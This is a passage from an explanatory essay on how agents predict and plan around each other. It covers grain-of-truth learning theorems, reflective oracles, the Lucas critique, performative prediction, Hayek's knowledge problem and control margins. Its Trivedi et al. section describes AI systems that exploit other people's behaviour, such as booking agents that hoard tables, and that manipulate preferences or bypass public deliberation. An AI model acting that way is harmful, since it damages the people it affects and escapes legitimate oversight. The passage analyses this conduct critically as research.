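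The planner could add the farmer's strategy to her list, but her best reply would then change, and so would the strategy that exploits that new reply. If she follows a definite rule, a farmer who knows it can work out which canal she will watch and pump from the other.

### When rational players learn to predict each other

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, found a condition under which players avoid this trap. Each player must give some positive probability to the strategy that the others really use. If $\sigma$ is the farmer's true strategy, the inspector's belief must have the form

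$$\alpha\,\sigma + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma', \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

where $\sigma'$ stands for everything else she considers possible. Her belief then contains a *grain of truth*. The weight $\alpha$ can be one in a million. If the players also know their own payoffs, update by Bayes' rule and maximise their expected payoff, with later nights counting for less, they eventually predict the course of the game accurately. Their play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

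The proof starts from the same inequality as Solomonoff's theorem. Because the inspector gives the true strategy weight $\alpha$, her probability for any history is at least $\alpha$ times its true probability. Evidence therefore can't lead her to rule out the true strategy, and her forecasts converge on the right odds. Once both players forecast almost correctly, each chooses a best reply to nearly what the other will do, which is roughly what an equilibrium requires. They may still be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. Kalai and Lehrer dealt with this by constructing an equilibrium with almost the same course of play.

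The condition can hold in a simple case. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) considers players who expect each other to cooperate until some date, or until the opponent defects, and then to defect for ever. The date may never come. The best reply is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect, which is a strategy of the same kind. Each player's belief therefore contains a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever.

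This no longer holds if the players also consider "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, because the best reply to the enlarged set of strategies is not in the set. Finding a large set that does contain its own best replies is called the *grain of truth problem*.

### Why an open mind isn't enough

Nachbar proved that in many games, players can't satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition just by considering a wide range of strategies. His theorem concerns sets of strategies that he calls "neutral". A neutral set treats the players alike and doesn't depend on the payoffs. If it contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the same strategy with north and south swapped. A player with more available actions never has fewer strategies in the set. And if the set contains a strategy that randomises, it also contains a non-random version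 that only picks actions the random one might have picked.

Nachbar showed that no belief lets a player both learn to predict every strategy in such a set and find a best reply inside it. For matching pennies this holds however patient the players are. For other games in which neither player has an action that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the opponent does, he proved it for impatient players. On the two canals, the argument runs as follows:

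1. Take any definite strategy $s$ in the inspector's set.
2. Let $s'$ be the farmer's strategy of working out which canal $s$ will watch and pumping from the other. It is a trivial variant of $s$, so it is in his set.
3. If she can learn to predict every strategy in his set, then when $s$ meets $s'$ she will eventually foresee that she is going to lose every night. She could expect to break even by tossing a coin, so $s$ is not a best reply to her beliefs.
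4. A random strategy is a best reply only if all its definite versions are too. The set contains one of these, and step 3 has already excluded it.

Each player therefore has to choose a strategy outside the set to play well. In the published version, Nachbar (1997) concludes that each will choose a strategy the other was certain would not occur. Adding more complicated strategies to the set only makes the best reply more complicated. If the set contains every deterministic strategy a computer can carry out, no computer can carry out the best reply, or even approximate it after every history of play.

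The theorem shows that considering many strategies possible doesn't guarantee successful learning, but it doesn't show that learning must fail. Players can still satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition if their beliefs rule out the right strategies, but then they are already partway to an equilibrium before the game begins. Norman (2022) also argues, in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, that Nachbar's requirement is stronger than convergence needs. Players only have to be able to learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy in the set. Under this weaker requirement, rational learning is possible in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, in which players want their choices to fit together. Matching pennies is harder because one player always wants to be unpredictable to the other.

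### Private payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a negative result that holds for all prior beliefs and all ways of learning from past moves. Their players are perfectly rational but don't know each other's exact payoffs. Before the first round, chance adds a small amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff, and each player sees only their own. The payoffs then stay fixed, and the players observe nothing about each other except their moves.

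The theorem starts with two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. If the amounts then added to the payoffs are small enough, it is certain for almost all payoffs that at least one player never learns to predict the other. Play also does not come close to an equilibrium. A player learns to predict the other if the average squared error of its forecast probabilities shrinks to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts.

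The proof is short if the players care only about tonight. Suppose both forecast well. If the inspector is sure to watch north, the farmer foresees it and pumps from the south, but then she foresees that and watches south. So at least one of them must be randomising. A perfectly rational player randomises only if both options have exactly the same expected payoff. Say a catch is worth $a$ to the inspector on the north canal and $b$ on the south, and a miss is worth nothing. If she forecasts that the farmer will pump from the north with probability 0.4, her options are equal only if $0.4a = 0.6b$, or $a/b = 1.5$. Her forecast depends on the moves so far, and only finitely many sequences of moves are possible by any given night. So only finitely many ratios would produce a tie, and a ratio drawn from a continuous range has probability zero of being one of them.

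Players who care about the future are harder to analyse because they can respond to each other in complicated ways without randomising. Foster and Young show that good forecasts would still require both players to randomise for many nights in a row, which is possible only for a set of payoffs with probability zero.

An outsider may nevertheless find the game easy to predict on average. Suppose each player chooses the best reply to how often the other has used each canal so far. In ordinary matching pennies, the overall frequencies then approach one half, even though neither player chooses at random. A water company could use this to estimate its yearly losses from each canal, but the inspector still wouldn't know which canal to watch on a given night.

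The result also depends on perfect rationality. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players who choose nearly best replies, regularly test their hypotheses about each other against recent moves, and replace any that fail. These players can randomise when two options are almost equal, so the argument from exact ties doesn't apply to them.

### Why AIXI can't model its equals

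Even AIXI, the ideal planner that gives weight to every computable environment, doesn't escape these problems. AIXI isn't computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI isn't computable either, and the first AIXI gives it no weight.

The same thing happens to weaker planners. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Hutter's computable version of AIXI, for instance, needs vastly more steps per decision than the agents it competes with. When two equally powerful agents are part of each other's environment, neither meets this requirement.

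This removes AIXI's guarantee where it would matter most. The bound on its forecasting errors is proportional to the length of the shortest program for the true environment. If there is no such program, the bound no longer limits the errors. AIXI still earns the highest reward averaged over its own class of environments, but none of those environments contains an equal. AIXI forecasts almost as well as any computable forecaster, so it could still predict a second AIXI well if some computable forecaster did, but nothing guarantees that such a forecaster exists.

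Adding the missing agent to the class of hypotheses leads to a loop, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, describes for two agents. If agent 2 adds agent 1's policy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change and so does its best policy. Agent 1 then has to add that new policy to its hypotheses, which changes agent 1's best policy, and agent 2's hypotheses are out of date again. A solution has to be a *fixed point*, a class that already contains the best policies of agents who draw their hypotheses from it.

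### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, provided the tool for constructing one. An oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary device that a program can query and that returns an answer no ordinary program could compute. A reflective oracle handles queries about programs that can themselves query the same oracle. Each query consists of a program $T$, which may toss coins, an input $x$ and a number $p$ between 0 and 1. It asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. The oracle must follow two rules:

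$$P(T \text{ outputs } 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{yes}, \qquad P(T \text{ outputs } 0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no}.$$

If the probability of a 1 is exactly $p$, the oracle may return either answer or pick one at random. The same is true in some cases where $T$ might never output anything.

The oracle's freedom to answer at random when a probability is exactly one half prevents a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would output 0, so the rules would require a no. If it always answered no, the program would output 1, so the rules would require a yes. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes with probability one half. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the rules allow the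 oracle to answer at random.

An oracle that obeys both rules for every program at once does exist, and Leike and colleagues use it to build a class that contains its own optimal agents:

1. The class consists of every environment that a coin-tossing program can produce with access to the oracle. If the program sometimes fails to output anything, the oracle's answers fill the gap. All computable environments are included.
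2. The agent's belief is a weighted average of all these environments. A program with the oracle can compute this average, so the belief is itself a member of the class.
3. To choose between two actions, the agent uses a program that outputs 1 with probability $(V_1 - V_2 + 1)/2$, where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the values of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. It asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may choose at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good.
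4. The agent is therefore also a program with the oracle. An environment that contains another agent of the same kind belongs to the class and has positive weight.

The last step establishes the grain of truth. The agent doesn't need a list of the other players either, because they are part of its environment, just as the rain is. A player the designer never mentioned, perhaps the farmer at the canal, already appears in some of the environments the agent considers.

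Suppose the inspector and the farmer at the two canals both choose in this way and know each other's programs. If the oracle sent the inspector north for certain, it would have to send the farmer south, and then it would have to send the inspector south too, which is a contradiction. The only consistent solution is that each chooses north with probability one half. The two options are then equally good for both players, which allows the oracle to randomise.

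The construction doesn't contradict the earlier theorems. Leike and colleagues note that definite optimal policies exist but that programs with the oracle typically can't compute them. The class can therefore contain a random strategy without its definite versions, so Nachbar's fourth step fails. Foster and Young assumed payoffs from a continuous range, in which any particular opponent has probability zero, whereas programs can be listed and each given a positive probability.

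### What the agents learn to do

Agents that start with such beliefs still have to learn from experience. If they know the game and only need to learn each other's strategies, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem should apply. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2016 paper didn't fully prove this, and they supply the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They find it particularly surprising that equilibria in which players randomise emerge, because nothing requires a Bayesian player to do so.

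If the agents don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues construct an inspector who watches north, north and south in a repeating pattern, and a farmer who always pumps from the north. The inspector catches him two nights out of three. He could escape every night by learning her pattern, and she could catch him every night by always watching the north. Neither tries, because each has a dogmatic prior and so expects zero reward forever after any change of policy.

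Agents can remedy this by exploring. If they all use Thompson sampling, in which each agent follows one randomly drawn hypothesis for a while before drawing another, the probability that each is playing a nearly optimal reply approaches 1. This holds in any multi-agent environment that a program with the oracle can produce. The agents still don't learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

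### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI and the agents built with reflective oracles predict how the world will respond to their actions, but treat those actions as free choices made from outside the world. Meulemans and colleagues drop this separation. Their *embedded Bayesian agents* have hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent and its surroundings. The agent predicts its own next action the same way it predicts the next observation.

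When agents predict each other, one agent's choice can be evidence about what the others will do. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a copy of itself. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Let $c$ be the probability that the other makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. The expected payoff is $3c$ for cooperating and $c + 5(1-c) = 5 - 4c$ for defecting, so cooperating is better if $c$ is greater than 5/7, about 71 per cent. With an exact copy, $c$ is close to 1.

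*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Its rival, causal decision theory, counts only what an action brings about. The agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, so a causal reasoner treats the copy's move as fixed and defects, because defecting earns more whatever that move is. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential answer is the rational one for agents that are part of the world they predict. Both sides can accept the arithmetic. They disagree about whether an agent should use a correlation that it doesn't cause.

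The agents start with a prior that favours simple universes, so they expect other agents to resemble them. If two agents run the same 1,000-bit program, a description of the universe needs to include it only once, whereas two unrelated programs of that length take 2,000 bits. Before seeing any evidence about how the other agent behaves, each agent therefore gives the universe with the copies about $2^{1000}$ times as much weight.

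Meulemans and colleagues define a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor to secure the grain of truth, and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles. Its hypotheses include all computable universes and also universes whose inhabitants use the inductor. They prove that such a predictor exists. Agents that use it can predict one another consistently, without an endless chain of separate models.

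Given a grain of truth, these agents converge on what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, which need not be a Nash equilibrium. Each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, two agents that always defect may never learn whether cooperation would have been matched. Under further conditions, the agents approach an *embedded equilibrium*, in which each policy is optimal given the actual correlations.

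Meulemans and colleagues call the agents with this universal prior idealised. They compare these agents to present AI systems built on models that predict both actions and observations. But the existence proof doesn't show how to build such an agent, or that a trained model has the required prior.

### What consistent prediction leaves open

These results show that, in principle, two agents can have correct models of each other even though each model includes the other, and neither has to be more powerful. A real planner would still have to compute its predictions. Leike and colleagues show that a computer can approach a reflective oracle in stages. At stage $k$, it looks for a table of answers to the first $k$ queries, to a precision of $2^{-k}$, that is consistent when the programs run for at most $k$ steps. If it can't extend a table, it goes back and changes an earlier one. At stage 10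 there are about $10^{30}$ possible tables, although the search needn't examine them all. The answers eventually converge, but nobody can tell from the current table how close they are to their final values.

There may also be more than one consistent prediction. A program might ask a reflective oracle whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Either answer would be correct. Two dam operators who must flush sediment on the same day face the same problem, because both choosing Saturday is consistent, and so is both choosing Sunday. One reflective oracle may select Saturday and another Sunday, so if the operators have different oracles, each can hold a prediction that is consistent by her own oracle and still be wrong about the other. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that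 all the players know. Agents built separately would need another source of this common knowledge, such as communication, a convention or a shared design.

Agents of unfamiliar design are hard to predict for a different reason. The class includes any agent that runs on an ordinary computer, but a long and unusual program starts with very little weight. If the shortest description of the valley and its agents takes 10 million bits, the bound on the total squared forecasting error is about 3.5 million. Learning may be much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Expecting others to be similar makes matters worse, because an agent that cooperates after mistaking a stranger for a copy of itself earns nothing if the stranger defects.

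An agent's past behaviour may not show which kind of program it is before the difference matters. A program that always cooperates and one that defects after 1,000 days of cooperation produce the same record for the first 1,000 days. That record can't change the relative probabilities assigned to the two programs, so the planner's forecast for day 1,001 depends on its prior or on other evidence, such as the agent's code.

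## What happens when other agents respond to the plan?

The farmers below the dam can upset its operator's plan just by planting to suit the release schedule, without having to predict what she will do. Her records show demand under an older schedule, and a new schedule can change what the farmers plant and how much water they need. More precise records of those years wouldn't help, since the old figures were correct for the old schedule.

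### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem when governments began to use statistical models to choose policies. Many of these models contained a Phillips curve, which links higher inflation to lower unemployment, and some economists concluded that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the models couldn't support this conclusion, even if they forecast the next few quarters well.

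Such a model estimates how firms and households behave from data on their past choices. Those choices depended on their expectations, which in turn depended on the policy at the time. A new policy changes those expectations, and so changes the behaviour that the model treats as fixed.

In one of Lucas's examples, sellers see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When a price rises, the seller can't tell whether her goods have become more valuable or everything has become dearer. She therefore produces more only if the price rises by more than she expected prices in general to rise. Suppose that output exceeds its trend by

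$$0.5 \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

per cent, and that inflation averages 2 per cent but varies between 0 and 4. The records will show output 1 per cent above trend in the years with 4 per cent inflation. If the government then raises inflation to 4 per cent every year, sellers come to expect it and the extra output disappears. Even the 0.5 isn't constant. In Lucas's model it falls when the general price level becomes more volatile, because sellers then attribute more of any price rise to inflation.

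Lucas said that nearly everything in his essay was already implicit in the work of Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman, but it was the first clear general statement of the argument. The essay proves that estimates made under an old policy can fail under a new one, but it does not prove that the failure is always large. Keynesian economists later looked for shifts in behaviour in response to new policies and doubted that these explained the high unemployment and inflation of the 1970s.

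Lucas also thought that some responses could be forecast. If a government changes course through a series of unannounced decisions, people find out gradually and their reactions are unpredictable. If it announces a rule that everyone understands, economists have some hope of estimating from past data how behaviour varies with the rule. Lucas concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must "take the latter into their confidence".

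### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The usual remedy for an outdated forecast is to refit the model to newer data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this succeeds. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

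Suppose the farmers' demand for water is 10 units plus 0.5 times the operator's published forecast, because they plant more when they expect her to prepare for high demand. In the first year she publishes nothing and demand is 10. Each year after that, she forecasts the previous year's demand. Her forecasts are 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching 20. A forecast of 20 would produce a demand of exactly 20, so she would have no reason to change it. If the farmers respond more strongly, with 1.2 in place of 0.5, the forecasts are 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and so on, growing until the farmers run out of land.

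In general, let $\theta$ be the settings of a model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of the data that appear once the model is in use. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss, or error score, on a data point $z$. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbf{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

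Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity, a limit on how far the data move when the settings change by one unit. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss as the settings vary. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the settings or the data change. For the squared error of the water forecast, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the sensitivity must be below 1. It is 0.5 in the case that converges and 1.2 in the case that doesn't. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is 0.5 in the case that converges.

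Retraining more cautiously can help when people overreact. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps. Suppose the farmers take a high forecast as a warning of shortage, so that demand is 50 minus 1.2 times the forecast. Starting from 20, the next forecasts are 26, 18.8 and 27.4, and the swings keep widening. If the operator moves only halfway towards the latest demand each year, her forecast goes to 23 and then stays close to 22.7, which matches the demand it produces. Caution doesn't help with the farmers who add 1.2 units for every unit forecast, because demand then exceeds any forecast she could publish.

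The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This assumption fails when farmers take years to change crops or remember last year's broken promise. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on real credit records but simulated how loan applicants would respond.

### A stable plan can be a bad one

Retraining finds a model that suits the data it produces, but another model might produce better data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss after everyone has responded:

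$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbf{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The optimum can differ from the stable point even when the only aim is accuracy. Suppose a farm plants rice with probability $0.6 + 0.2f$, where $f$ is the forecast probability. The stable forecast is 0.75, since that forecast makes the true probability 0.75. But a forecast of 0.83 has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188. It overstates the true probability but also raises it to 0.77, and an outcome closer to certain is easier to predict. A program trained to be accurate after people respond to its forecasts can therefore score better by pushing them towards predictable behaviour.

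Retraining can converge to the worst choice, as in an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021). The same could happen at the reservoir. The operator chooses a pumping capacity $c$ between 0 and 10. The pumps cost $c^2/2$, and each unit of capacity is worth $v$. Farmers buy more irrigation equipment when there is more capacity, so that $v = 0.75c$. If the operator treats $v$ as fixed, her best choice is $c = v$. Starting at 10, she cuts the capacity to 7.5, then 5.6, then 4.2, and so on towards 0. But the net benefit after the farmers respond is $0.75c^2 - 0.5c^2 = 0.25c^2$, so her cuts reduce it from 25 towards 0.

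Perdomo and colleagues showed that every stable point lies within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimum, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Retraining therefore gets close to the best choice if people respond weakly. In the pumping example this bound is 15, which is larger than the whole range of capacities.

### When exploiting a pattern destroys it

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) apply this thinking to powerful AI systems. They imagine booking programs that reserve restaurant tables their users may not need, and restaurants that overbook in response. Each program does its task well, but the restaurants stand empty while hundreds of people can't get a table.

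They call a design "solipsistic" if it assumes that the world doesn't depend on the system's policy, that the data stay the same from training to use, and that other agents are objects to predict instead of strategists. In practice, other agents adapt to a policy $\pi$, so the probabilities of what follows each action depend on $\pi$ itself. Trivedi and colleagues call this *endogenous non-stationarity*. The difference between the score that historical data predict, $J_{\text{train}}$, and the score in use, $J_{\text{deploy}}$, is the *train-test-deploy gap*. Optimisation is *self-undermining* at a given point if changing the policy in the direction that most improves the training score makes the real score worse:

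$$\nabla J_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla J_{\text{deploy}} < 0$$

Suppose the farmers have always left 20 units of their water allotment in the dam as a reserve for autumn. The operator decides to sell a power company a share $s$ of whatever they leave. The more she sells, the less reason they have to save, so they leave only $20(1-s)$ units.

| Share sold | Sales expected from old records | Water the farmers leave | Actual sales |
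|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 75% | 15 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Above 50 per cent, each increase in the share of water the operator sells looks better in the old records but works out worse. New records don't help her, because selling more seems profitable as long as the farmers leave any water. She ends up trying to sell all of it, and the farmers leave none.

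Trivedi and colleagues prove that optimisation undermines itself when other agents respond smoothly, their adaptation harms the optimiser, and the response is strong enough to outweigh the direct gain. The result therefore covers only patterns that an optimiser exploits at other people's expense. Farmers who plant to suit a reliable schedule are also adapting, but this makes the operator's job easier. Trivedi and colleagues expect the problem to grow with capability, since deeper exploitation gives others a stronger reason to adapt.

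### Can prediction replace participation?

Trivedi and colleagues reject the view that other agents' responses are simply one more thing to predict. They give two independent reasons, one about knowledge and the other about legitimacy.

The argument about knowledge has three parts. First, deploying a powerful system on a large scale creates new situations that no historical data describe. Second, people who know that a system is predicting their behaviour may change it in response. Third, other agents have too many possible combinations of beliefs, goals and procedures to model, unless the modeller treats those agents as fixed, which repeats the original mistake of assuming they won't respond to the plan.

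The argument about legitimacy applies even if a system could foresee every response. In an open society, people can challenge important decisions through public procedures, contribute what they know and demand reasons. A system that imposes its solution bypasses these procedures. Any single objective also favours some values over others and so settles disagreements that a democracy deliberately leaves open. The system may even shape the preferences it is supposed to serve. Trivedi and colleagues treat these points as limits on which solutions are admissible, not as drawbacks to weigh against efficiency. They want AI systems to cooperate, by which they mean taking part in the process through which a society chooses among its possible equilibria.

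### Planning as a Stackelberg leader

Game theory offers the planner a better method than retraining. In a *Stackelberg game*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a leader commits to a plan and the followers then choose their best responses. If $r(p)$ is the response to plan $p$ and $V$ is the leader's score, she should choose

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} V(p, r(p)).$$

The operator who knows how the farmers will respond sells 50 per cent of their reserve and gets 5 units, the maximum possible. Perdomo and colleagues point out that when people adapt to a published classifier, such as a bank's credit model, the Stackelberg solution and the performative optimum are the same.

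The leader needs to know $r(p)$ for plans that nobody has tried. Records from years when the operator sold nothing can't show how quickly the farmers will stop saving. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), research on performative prediction deals with this by assuming that responses vary smoothly, while other models start from the agents' utilities. Both assumptions can be wrong. The operator could also run a trial, but people may treat a trial differently from a permanent change. Lucas observed that when people know a tax rise is temporary, they immediately spend a larger share of their remaining income. Similarly, farmers won't plant orchards in response to a schedule that lasts one summer.

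She also has to keep her word. Once the farmers have left 10 units in the dam, she could sell all 10 instead of the promised 5. If they expect that, they will leave nothing. So the leader's advantage depends on the followers believing her commitment, perhaps because a law or contract enforces it.

Even a credible plan may have more than one outcome. Suppose a new canal is worth joining only if at least 30 of 50 farmers join. "Everyone joins" and "nobody joins" are both equilibria, and the operator's plan doesn't determine which one occurs. Trivedi and colleagues use the term *equilibrium selection risk* for the harm a system does by moving people from a good equilibrium to a worse one. The leader's method also requires the other agents to follow. If a second dam operator is trying to commit first, the two must go back to predicting each other.

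Finally, the best plan may be hard to compute. Perdomo and colleagues showed that even when the original loss is well behaved and people respond only weakly, the loss after they respond can be non-convex, so that the usual ways of minimising it fail.

The Stackelberg reply therefore answers part of the argument about knowledge. A forecast can influence people and still be right, as the forecast of 20 units was, and the operator can often work with total demand instead of modelling each farmer. Novel plans are a harder problem because the leader has to know $r(p)$ in advance, and a more capable planner is more likely to find plans unlike anything on record. Trivedi and colleagues cite financial markets, where decades of modelling haven't produced reliable long-range predictions. This is good evidence about rivals who profit from any predictable pattern, but weaker evidence about farmers who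 want the forecast to be accurate.

A better model doesn't remove the objection about legitimacy. Part of the objection is about consequences, since people resist arrangements they consider illegitimate, and a leader could include that resistance in $r(p)$. The rest is a moral claim that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Someone who judges plans only by their results may reject that claim, but still has to ask whose results count. For example, selling half the reserve is best for the operator, but the farmers lose water they had saved.

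### Hayek's knowledge problem

$r(p)$ depends mostly on knowledge that the followers have and the planner lacks. In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner claimed that a central board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could ever have that information. Much of it is what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is about to travel half empty. Official statistics lose this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions, with prices to coordinate them.

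Suppose two farms need 10 units of water each on average, but this week one needs 5 and the other 15. An operator who knows only the average gives each 10. If the farmers can trade, the first sells 5 units to the second, and the operator never needs to learn what either farm needs this week. She could ask them, but if their answers determine their allotments, both have a reason to exaggerate.

Cass Sunstein (2024), in *The AI Calculation Debate*, uses Hayek's argument to dispute the idea that AI could make central planning work. He says that AI couldn't have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. He attributes this to missing data rather than randomness, since too many factors matter and people influence each other. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) summarises his main example, a challenge in which 160 teams used machine learning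 and years of detailed data to predict outcomes for families with unmarried parents. Sunstein says the models did "only slightly better" than chance.

That challenge predates current AI systems, and it concerned individual families, whereas a planner often needs only totals. For example, a dam operator can predict the valley's demand quite well without knowing which farmer will fall ill. Sunstein concedes that AI may give accurate probability ranges even for complex systems, and that some of these ranges may narrow as AI improves.

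Other economists think that AI changes the case. Daron Acemoglu (2023) suggested that it may have fundamentally altered the terms of Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a firm with a headquarters and $N$ local managers. If local knowledge can't leave a manager's head, the firm does better when the managers control their own equipment, because they then have more reason to invest effort. But AI can record and transfer much of this knowledge, and it lets headquarters process more of it. Central control is then certain to do better if

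$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of effort, $K$ is the number of local units that headquarters can process, and $\alpha$ is the share of that value, before the multiplication, that a manager could achieve alone. With 100 units and $\alpha = 0.2$, coordination must multiply the value by about 6 if headquarters can process only 20 units, but by only 1.2 if it can process all 100.

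Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give Walmart as an early example. It began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local control will still have the advantage in some cases, because of rare situations, communication delays, unforeseeable events and people's wish for human decisions, but they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

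Walmart's success is evidence that a firm can coordinate its own shops, whose managers have to follow instructions. But its customers and suppliers remain free to respond, and Walmart relies on market prices to decide what to sell. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Heng-fu Zou accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning but argues that Hayek's central point still holds. Sinclair Davidson likewise thinks AI can help people process more information but doesn't make central planning viable.

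More data also helps less with Lucas's problem than with Hayek's. Sensors in every field could give the operator this week's 5 and 15 units without any trading. They can't record what the farmers would plant under a schedule she has never used. Once she introduces it, though, the sensors would show her the new crops within weeks, in time to change the releases that summer.

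## How does control engineering deal with what its models leave out?

Engineers use feedback, such as changing the releases once the sensors show the new crops, because no model is complete. But a correction that is too strong or too late can turn a small deviation into a large one. Control theorists therefore study how wrong a model can be before feedback based on it does harm.

### Stability and margins

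Let $x_t$ be how far the water in a canal is above its target on day $t$. Each day the operator lowers the level by $k$ times the deviation, so that

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - kx_t = (1-k)\,x_t.$$

The number $k$ is the *gain* of the feedback. With a gain of 0.5, a deviation of 8 cm shrinks to 4, 2 and then 1. With a gain of 1.5 she overcorrects, but the deviation still shrinks, to −4, 2 and then −1. With a gain of 2.5 it grows, to −12, 18 and then −27. The loop is *stable* if every deviation shrinks towards zero, which here requires a gain between 0 and 2.

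Suppose the model is wrong about the gate, and each order moves the water $m$ times as far as expected. The real gain is then $mk$, so an operator who chose $k = 0.5$ is safe as long as $m$ is below 4. That limit of 4 is her *gain margin*. Engineers usually give gain margins in decibels, where a factor of 2 is about 6 dB.

Delay can also make the loop unstable. If the operator works from yesterday's reading, the loop is stable only for gains below 1, so the gain of 1.5 no longer works. When the level rises and falls regularly, engineers express a delay as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. A correction that arrives half a cycle late adds water when the level is already high. The *phase margin* is the extra lag a loop can take before it becomes unstable, measured at the frequency where a signal returns from one trip round the loop at its original size. If a cycle at that frequency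 takes 12 hours, a phase margin of 60 degrees allows two more hours of delay.

### Doyle's counterexample

By the 1960s, engineers could compute the best feedback rule for any linear model if the score was a sum of squares. When the controller can measure the whole state, this rule, the linear-quadratic regulator, is guaranteed to tolerate at least 60 degrees of extra phase lag and to stay stable if the control has half its expected effect (the 6 dB margin) or more.

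Most controllers can't measure the whole state, so they use an estimator, which runs the model alongside the real system and corrects the model's state with the available measurements. The best estimator combined with the best feedback rule is still optimal in the model, but John Doyle showed in 1978 that this combination has no guaranteed margins.

His example has two state variables:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w,\qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + m u + w,\qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

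A dot means a rate of change, $u$ is the control and $w$ is a random disturbance. The only measurement is $y$, with random error $v$. The model assumes $m = 1$. Without control, any deviation grows exponentially. The controller has to keep the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$ low. The best rule sets $u$ to $-f$ times the sum of the two estimated states, where $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$. The best estimator corrects its estimates with strength $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the disturbance relative to the measurement error.

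The two real states and two estimates change together, at rates given by the roots of a polynomial in $s$ of degree four. Its last two terms are

$$\big[d+f-4+2(m-1)df\big]\,s \;+\; \big[1+(1-m)df\big],$$

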